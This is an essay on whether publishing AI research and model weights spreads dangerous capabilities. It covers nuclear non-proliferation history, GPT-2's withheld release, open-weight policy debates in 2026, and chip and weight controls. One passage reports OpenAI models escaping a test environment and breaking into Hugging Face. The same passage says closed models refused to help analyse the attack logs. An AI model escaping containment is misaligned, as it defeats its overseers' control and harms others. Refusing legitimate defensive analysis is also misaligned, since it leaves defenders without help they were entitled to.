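# Dissemination versus non-proliferation: when publishing AI research spreads dangerous capabilities

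## What is published, and what can proliferate

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly shared their papers, code and data openly, and often their trained models too. Dissemination means sharing research so that anyone may read, check, use and build on it. Proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability to people, groups or states that did not have it, and non-proliferation is the policy of preventing this. Disseminating most AI research does not cause proliferation. The risk comes from research that is useful to nearly everyone but that a few people could use to cause harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws for the people who repair them will also find those flaws for attackers.

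### A norm of science and a policy for bombs

Dissemination is the older idea. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that spreading knowledge had become one of the culture's highest values, and that scientists now had to defend it. He called the norm of sharing "communism", in quotation marks. A scientific finding is "a product of social collaboration" (quoted in Hillmert, 2021, *Normative Structure of Social Science*), so it belongs to the community, though the discoverer still gets credit for it.

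Machine learning researchers adopted this norm eagerly. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, writes that the field's early leaders created it deliberately. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the backlash against a new paywalled journal and top conferences' growing demands for code and data as evidence of this norm. They add that practice has always fallen short of the norm. Few laboratories always publish working systems, and many papers lack the detail needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

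The term "non-proliferation" comes from nuclear diplomacy, where diplomats first called the danger "dissemination". On 4 December 1961 the UN General Assembly (1961) adopted an Irish-drafted resolution on the "Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons". It called for an agreement under which the nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons, or transmit "the information necessary for their manufacture", to states that had none. The states without nuclear weapons would undertake not to make or acquire them. According to *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, by the Irish diplomat Seán Ronan (1961), the delegation added the clause about information to the final text on 29 November, because the previous year's resolution had contained the idea and it seemed best to keep it. France would have abstained in a vote, so the Irish arranged for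 the Assembly to adopt the text by acclamation.

The agreement itself, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, followed in 1968. Article I commits the nuclear-weapon states, meaning those that had exploded a device before 1967, not to transfer such weapons to anyone and not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" other states to make them. This general ban on assistance replaces the earlier, separate wording about information. Article II commits the other states not to make, receive or seek help with such weapons. The treaty also promotes dissemination, since Article IV commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses.

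Keeping both promises is hard because nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that people can use the same results to help or to harm. Ronan reports that during the 1961 debate, Iraq's delegate accused Israel of building a reactor that could be used to make weapons, and Israel's delegate answered that the research was peaceful. A reactor's design could not have settled the dispute. Article III of the treaty therefore relies on monitoring the material. Non-nuclear states accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose task is to verify that nobody diverts fissionable material from power stations and laboratories into bombs.

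That solution depends on material that is hard to make and can be counted, and the analogy with AI is weakest here. A state that knows how a bomb works must still produce enriched uranium or plutonium. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file. Its weights, the learned numbers that together with the model's architecture make up the working system, can be copied at almost no cost, and whoever shares them keeps the original. No one can recall the copies once they are released, but a laboratory can always release later what it withholds today, as Crootof observes.

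Computing power is the closest thing AI has to fissile material. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains that many proposals for governing AI rely on it because chips are physical, few firms make them, and the largest clusters are hard to hide. But training is the stage that uses enough computing power to be conspicuous. Someone who downloads a trained model's weights skips that stage and needs only enough hardware to run the model. Controlling chips can therefore slow the development of new models, but it does much less to limit the copying of existing ones.

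### What a publication hands over

"Publishing" covers several acts. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list what AI researchers can release, from basic insights through code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. The list below adds two items, the bare news of a success and hosted access (use of a model that stays on the developer's servers).

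| Object | What the recipient gets | What the recipient must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| News that something is possible | Confidence that an attempt can succeed | The idea, and everything below it |
| Idea | A direction to try | A working method, code, data, computing power |
| Detailed method | The design, the settings and the training procedure | Code, data, computing power, skill in fixing what breaks |
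| Code | Programs that train or run a model | Data and computing power, or else finished weights |
| Data | Training material, already collected and cleaned | Method, code, computing power |
| Weights | A finished model to run, copy and modify | Hardware to run it, and skill to adapt it |
| Hosted access | Answers from a model that someone else runs | An account that the developer is willing to keep open |

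The table does not rank the objects by danger. Hosted access is easier for a beginner to use than weights, but it is the only entry that the developer can monitor and withdraw. The developer can do neither with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The gaps listed in the right-hand column also tend to close. Shevlane and Dafoe, who ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders, note that a paper without code is harder for unskilled people to apply but often prompts others to write the missing tools.

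The upper rows may be dangerous even though they look harmless, and *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), explains why. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard, because its details could help someone build the weapon. The idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction is an idea hazard, because a suitably prepared developer can work out the rest. Even a demonstration that such a bomb works helps a rival, who then knows that the effort is not wasted. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone points to a potent idea that was already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and a warning can shorten that search.

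A clumsy attempt at secrecy can also draw attention to the information it is meant to hide. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom does not weigh such hazards against the benefits of information, so calling a paper an information hazard does not settle whether its author should publish it.

### GPT-2 and the first withheld language model

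These questions reached the wider AI field on 14 February 2019, when the research laboratory OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (its weights) and was trained on the text of eight million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it was trained only to predict the next word. It nevertheless gained some ability to answer questions, summarise and translate, and it could continue almost any opening in a matching style. On familiar subjects it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, but its errors included descriptions of fires burning under water.

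GPT-2 was an early example of general-purpose AI, meaning models and methods that serve many tasks, harmless and harmful, without being built for any one of them. OpenAI hoped for uses such as writing assistants and better translation, but feared others such as misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. All of these uses relied on the same capability, so OpenAI could not remove the harmful ones and keep the helpful ones. It concluded that nobody could control research of this kind without slowing AI as a whole.

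OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it aimed to keep their number small at first and give the field time to talk.

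OpenAI released the rest in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the episode, says the purpose was to allow time between releases for analysing risks and benefits. A model with 355 million parameters followed in May, when selected partners also received the two larger sizes, and one with 774 million came out in August. The technology news site Synced (2019) reported the full model's release on the day it came out, 5 November, which was 264 days after the announcement.

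At each stage OpenAI had to judge what people now call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. In May it reasoned that releasing the 355-million-parameter model would change little because many actors could already train something as capable. Before the November release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to go ahead. This reasoning is weak because the baseline moves with every release. The May model scored 6.07, and a developer who compares each version only with its predecessor can accept a large total increase through a series of small ones. Shevlane and Dafoe object to the related habit of discounting a risk because some other group will soon publish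 the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet released a full-size model. Soon afterwards Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, released one. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. OpenAI had not released its dataset, so they followed its description and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They guessed at the filtering because OpenAI had not published its criteria, and their attempts to reach its researchers for other details failed. They based their code and most settings on Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen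 Institute for AI. On most test sets their model predicted text about as well as the original.

The students took this as proof that withholding was futile. It does show that the barrier was low, but much of what they needed had been published by another laboratory, the Grover team, which was at first withholding its own largest weights. Replication also took some effort. Connor Leahy, a self-described "curious hacker" who rebuilt the full model alone, complained at length in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* about Google's documentation and error messages. Leahy had planned to release the model but, Crootof reports, decided not to, to help the field form norms for responsible release. The withholding therefore worked for some months partly because people who could have released the model chose not to.

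Many others thought the exercise misguided. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to win attention, and some suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton considered the decision either futile or a disingenuous way of creating hype. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he argued instead that the dangers were real and required more openness, so that researchers could study them. Gokaslan compared OpenAI's delay of many months with the delay of about one month that is common when researchers disclose a software flaw. Others defended OpenAI. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, argued that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable path for the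 field. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, someone had to create them.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or actual cases. Tests did show potential for misuse. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real ones from the *New York Times*, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low for the tool to be used alone. The detector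 was itself dual-use, and OpenAI published it knowing that forgers could use it to practise evasion.

In November 2019, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. It said this on the day it released the full model, so the statement covers only the smaller versions and whatever people had done with replicas. OpenAI also admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The record doesn't show whether GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing or the slow release helped, though the model's unreliable prose and the early replicas make the first explanation more likely. Later systems were misused, and OpenAI has since written that it was slow to deal with some instances because it had no clear policy on them.

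The students' substitute for the withheld dataset remained in use after the dispute. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads a month. Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024) noted that by May 2024 a reader with a rented server could train the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released at the start, from scratch in an hour and a half.

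## The case for publishing by default

Most people who favour open publication want it to be the default, with exceptions. They think researchers should not need a special reason to publish, and that anyone who wants to stop a publication should have to justify stopping it. Their several arguments for this default rest on different premises, some much more likely to be true than others.

### Scrutiny and safety research

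Developers may be poor judges of their own systems' safety. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) offers two conjectures about why outsiders' views are especially useful on safety. Developers who overrate a system's capabilities soon find out because the system fails, but their beliefs about its safety are tested less often, so misplaced optimism can last longer. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it, while a developer's staff have more to gain from a capable product.

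According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), outsiders can compare a released model's behaviour with the developer's claims, search it for bugs and biases, and rehearse attacks with the public tools real attackers would use. Supporters of releasing models often compare the practice with open-source software. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt (2026) that programmers have historically patched public code faster than code kept secret.

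The comparison with ordinary software works for finding flaws but is weaker for fixing them. When someone patches ordinary software, the people at risk can install the patch. With a dangerous open-weight model, the risk comes from the attacker's copy, which the attacker has no reason to update.

Hosted access is also too limited for some safety research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, often requires the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). This argument depends on closed developers not giving outsiders the same access privately, and on findings about open models carrying over to more capable closed ones. Weights alone are also not always enough, since,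 as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can repeat a model's training without its data and code.

Defenders sometimes need a model whose use nobody else can block. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Hugging Face then asked closed commercial models to analyse the attack logs. The models refused on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines. The Next Web reported that one of these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, reviewed more than 17,000 actions. The developers of the closed models could have met the same need by exempting a known defender from their safeguards, but they had not done so when Hugging Face needed help.

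Openness should also let the public see what laboratories are doing, but the evidence for this is mixed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall reflects new scoring criteria and newly added companies, but several companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

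Developers of open models scored better on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. A company can evidently release a model's weights and still say little about how it made the model. Concern about secrecy is therefore a better reason to require disclosure than to release weights.

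### Power and the spread of benefits

A group that withholds a capability from others still has it. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that reduced openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for co-founding OpenAI, saying in a 2015 interview quoted by Bostrom that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

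This argument assumes that sharing research also shares power, which Bostrom doubts. Once everyone has the same algorithms, computing power largely decides who leads, and the rich and powerful can buy more of it. If the last missing piece is instead a clever idea, openness could let a small group add that idea to everyone else's work and take the lead. Released weights spread power further than papers do, because someone else has already paid for the training. But running and adapting the largest open models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues point out. Openness probably does more to reduce the leading companies' control than to give everyone equal power.

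A simpler argument for publishing is that it benefits the public. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and few universities or poorer countries could afford that. If a model is released, they pay only to run and adapt it. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patients' records there, and a small team can adapt it to a language that commercial developers neglect.

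These gains will last only if companies keep making things worth releasing. Bostrom notes that a rule forcing them to share could reduce investment, since they would earn less from their discoveries. A voluntary decision to publish is less likely to have that effect. Companies also have selfish reasons to be open, because talented researchers want to publish and free software can increase demand for something else the company sells. Bostrom's best guess was that voluntary openness about basic research speeds up progress and does more good than harm in the near and medium term.

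### Openness and the race to advanced AI

Bostrom is much less confident about the long term. Very advanced AI raises two problems: making it do what its designers intend, and ensuring that the people who control it serve the common good. Openness could make the first problem harder by tightening the race between developers.

Suppose a necessary safeguard takes six months to build, and developers can only start on it once the rest of the system works. A developer with a two-year lead could build it and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without the safeguard. A safeguard that makes the system a hundred times slower creates the same problem.

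The example was hypothetical in 2017 but looks less remote now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. If a leading developer stopped for six months, anyone might then be able to download a model about as good as its own. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that in late July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development.

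Bostrom weighs this drawback against some long-term benefits. Outsiders could contribute to safety work, and a small group would be less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Developers who expected to share in a rival's success would also have less reason to cut corners. A laboratory could publish freely now, when Bostrom thinks openness does less harm, and stop when the race becomes dangerous, but such a reversible policy would not reassure rivals that the laboratory will share the eventual benefits.

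The balance also depends on whose interests count. Faster progress matters a great deal to people alive today, who might otherwise die before the largest benefits arrive. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, which Bostrom thinks closer competition could increase. Laboratories can avoid much of this conflict by treating each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques seems "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, as long as it does not reveal too much else, and openness about goals and governance is generally welcome. The danger of a tighter race comes mainly from sharing code and scientific methods.

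### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend openness more firmly, partly because they reject the idea that superintelligence is imminent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology that people and institutions will take time to adopt. They write that policymakers should "reject nonproliferation" and build resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

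Much of the case for publishing by default is that restrictions would be hard to enforce. Many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, states can easily afford to train leading models, and training keeps getting cheaper. A government trying to contain the technology would have to monitor more and more people, while malicious actors ignored its licensing rules.

Successful non-proliferation would create its own risks. If a few models supported most applications, attackers could exploit the same flaw across all those applications, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that had relied on keeping the capability scarce would also be badly exposed if someone stole the weights.

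Resilience means placing defences where the harm would happen. A would-be bioterrorist with help from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They also propose rewarding people who find security flaws, including flaws in systems outside the technology industry. These defences would work whichever model an attacker used, or if the attacker used none.

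Their main precedent is software security. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders, who had better access to the systems under test. The transition was still painful, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the internet's early years 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

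The argument is weakest in its reliance on resilience, which protects people only if someone builds it. Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on this "underwhelming" and expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real risk. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they argue that restriction gains a few months at most, so governments should use those months to build defences. That is a good reason not to rely on restriction alone, but a weaker reason to give up the extra months, especially while the defences are missing.

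They support open models, but write that if superintelligence does arrive, wide release could make it harder to control. They therefore recommend promoting open releases cautiously and being ready to change course.

### The open letter of July 2026

Many of these arguments reappeared in a lobbying campaign in the summer of 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials accused Chinese laboratories of copying American models and were considering sanctions. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, in Tom's Hardware, described a renewed push to ban Chinese models.

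On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Techdirt credits Nvidia with putting it together, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says Microsoft "shepherded" it. Fortune (2026) names both companies as the coalition's leaders.

The signatories asked the US government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a common and legitimate technique, and said targeted laws and contracts should deal with unlawful copying.

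They conceded that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models can also fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", that dependence on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They even said that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

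The first 25 signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware pointed out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign.

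Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that they widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. But he rejected two of the letter's safety claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. For example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccination campaign takes years.

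Amodei proposed three other measures for the United States: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against "industrial-scale distillation", and requiring safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would show whether a particular open model posed extra risk. Amodei acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to be effective.

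Masnick replied that Anthropic opposed a ban on open models while asking for a ban on the conditions that make good ones possible. He argued that if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. This objection is fair for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it doesn't address Amodei's stated reason for the crackdown, which was to slow authoritarian governments' progress towards more powerful AI. An American safety test would not affect a model that China's army kept for itself.

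Masnick also warned that mandatory testing could become formalities that only the largest companies could afford. The proposals that Amodei welcomed would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, but would still impose costs on any small company that tried to release a model near the frontier.

Each side had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and each additional model people run can increase demand for them. This is Bostrom's point about free software raising sales of other products. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else can run, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese models would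 shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been the goal.

Commercial interest doesn't predict every position. OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models only days before it signed. Commercial interest also doesn't show who is right, but it is a reason to give more weight to evidence that neither side paid for. Even the framework by Tse and colleagues has a co-author with a commercial interest, the Chinese developer Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2.

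### From the general case to a particular release

Even if openness does more good than harm overall, publishing a particular model could still be wrong. The benefits of thousands of harmless papers don't offset the damage from a dangerous one, because researchers could publish the harmless papers without publishing the dangerous one.

Many supporters of openness accept this. Tse and colleagues write that the benefits they list do not "by themselves determine" whether a developer should release a specific frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Bostrom would make exceptions for work such as code for autonomous weapons, but observes that basic AI research rarely has a single application that could justify an exception.

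Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on publishing penalise the people who build and use a tool for what a few criminals might do with it, often before anyone has shown that the harm will occur. They think restrictions should therefore have to meet a higher standard of proof, particularly where better defences could prevent the same harm. They also ask those who want restrictions to say where they would stop, since limits on open models could lead to required approval for every release and even to controls on researchers' movements. In the 1990s the US government restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but it later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that laboratories could cite misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves.

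Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if American developers withdrew, people around the world would still download open models, mostly Chinese ones, and some might be more dangerous. Hedlin instead wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, partly to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove. The plan depends on research that has not yet succeeded for frontier models, but it does not take the safety of any release for granted.

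These replies make a good case for a presumption in favour of publishing. Releasing an ordinary paper or a modest model by mistake usually does little harm, and reviewing everything would be slow and open to abuse. The replies are much less persuasive when tests have found a serious danger in a particular model, because the general benefits of openness are no answer to that evidence.

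## The case for restricting dangerous capabilities

People who want to restrict dangerous AI capabilities can accept nearly all of the case for openness. Their concern is a small class of models and findings, and their argument for treating that class differently goes roughly like this:

1. Some capabilities could let a few people do harm on a massive scale.
2. Nobody can take a capability back once it is public.
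3. When millions of people have a capability, a disaster needs only a tiny share of them to be malicious.
4. So once the possible harm is large enough, the publisher should have to show that release is safe. Critics should not have to show that it is dangerous.

### What the argument depends on

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates the danger with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had limited expertise, but they killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A similar group with an expert AI adviser might make a pathogen instead. Unlike sarin, a pathogen copies itself, so a small release could cause a pandemic.

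Some dangerous knowledge is also of very little use for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of research on enriching uranium. In the 1960s, a centrifuge blueprint would have helped India or Pakistan develop a bomb, but it would not have helped anyone build a better bunker.

The argument from irreversibility applies most clearly to model weights. Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put it in *Beyond the Binary*. Developers can't monitor or withdraw them, and licences don't reliably prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway. Well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by adapting it to a new task, and standard tests often miss the change.

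Because a release can't be undone, it can be worth waiting to learn whether it is dangerous. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 12 units but has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm worth 100. Releasing immediately gains 2 units on average (12 minus 10), which is better than never releasing. Now suppose that some months of testing would reveal whether the harm is real, at a loss of 1 unit. A developer who tests first, and releases only a safe model, gains 9.8 units on average (nine-tenths of 12, minus 1). The advantage comes entirely from what the tests reveal, so a developer who delays without testing only loses the unit.

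Irreversibility alone, though, is a weak reason to restrict publication, since a harmless theorem can't be unpublished either. It makes a mistake permanent, but someone still has to show that publishing would be a mistake.

The argument about malicious users rests partly on probability. If each of *n* users independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten million users and a probability of one in ten million each, the chance is about 63%. If the probability is one in a million each, at least one disaster is practically certain.

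The value of *p* is hard to estimate. It is lower than the share of people who would like to cause a disaster, since most of them would fail. Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because the largest open models are hard to run and adapt. Such groups are far fewer than the people who can download a model. This protection weakens as developers build smaller models with the same abilities.

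The case for restriction depends mostly on the claim that a few people could use the capability to do mass harm. Without that claim, the same reasoning would justify suppressing a tool for writing spam. The claim can be wrong if attackers mainly lack something other than knowledge, such as materials or laboratory skill, or if defenders can respond in time.

The evidence poses problems for both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that some AI systems without biological safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological work requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and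 Moonshot AI did about as well. If such tests measured everything a terrorist needs, the capability was already public by then. Yet in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. The tests may overstate the danger, or too little time may have passed. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. It is some evidence about the models already released, but not much about stronger ones.

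Some advocates of restriction would have developers release a model openly only on credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. Taken literally, this standard could become a permanent ban, because no test can prove that nobody will ever misuse a model. Waiting also does irreversible harm, because publishing a result next year won't help a patient who needed it this year. The burden of proof should probably grow with the possible harm, which doesn't depend on capability alone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that two equally capable models can warrant different decisions if, for example, attackers already have a substitute for one of them.

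### Chips, weights and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known attempt to turn this argument into a policy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They want the great powers to deter one another from reckless bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, and to compete in other ways, such as making chips. They also want states to keep the most dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

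Hendrycks and colleagues aim their non-proliferation proposals at terrorists rather than superpowers. Superpowers will have advanced AI anyway, and threats can restrain them. Terrorists are less predictable, so the proposals are meant to limit what they can do.

Governments would control advanced AI chips as they do enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and buyers with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. Updated firmware could let a chip estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut itself down if it was in a country where it wasn't allowed.

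Hendrycks and colleagues propose that companies guard their weights well enough to prevent theft by terrorists and leaks by employees acting on principle. They think companies could not plausibly secure weights against a superpower, and that trying would drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They also suspect that publicly releasing a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction would be far worse than having it stolen by a rival state. They propose an international agreement, drawing on the Biological Weapons Convention, that would prohibit releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

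The remaining measures apply to models the public can use through hosted access. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities. A virologist with a legitimate need could then get fuller access. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause a catastrophe.

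The plan is more modest than the comparison with uranium suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be foolproof, and they write that non-proliferation is not a permanent solution to misuse. It would give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build much the same defences, so part of the disagreement is about how much time restriction can gain and how much is worth giving up for that time.

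Chip controls probably become less effective each year. Kembery cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that if 2024 trends continued, the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold within five years. A group that can't get enough chips to train a dangerous model today might need very few later.

The proposed agreement on virologist models, which is meant to stop terrorists, has a different problem. It works only if every country whose developers could release such a model joins. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can now freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals have cooperated out of self-preservation before. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material, and helped secure the stocks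 after the Soviet Union collapsed. China has a similar reason to fear a terrorist with a pathogen, but to cooperate it would have to believe that the models its own companies release could help a terrorist make one.

### The physicists' secret

Physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery to themselves in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, he wanted to keep further work private. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). They disagreed about the burden of proof. Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would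 happen and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot. In reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter, as Weart describes it, was much vaguer. Szilard wrote that perhaps someone should take steps, and that a cable might follow. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

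The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked it to delay printing, and Fermi went along because the majority wanted it. On 31 March Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a more practical scheme. Authors would submit papers as usual, but journals would hold them until publication seemed harmless. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists agreed to support the scheme, and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted it would work.

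Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, and his team doubted that everyone would honour a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. If others published first, the team might also lose funding for its work on nuclear power. A muddled news report had led them to think the key result was already public in America. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then started official research programmes.

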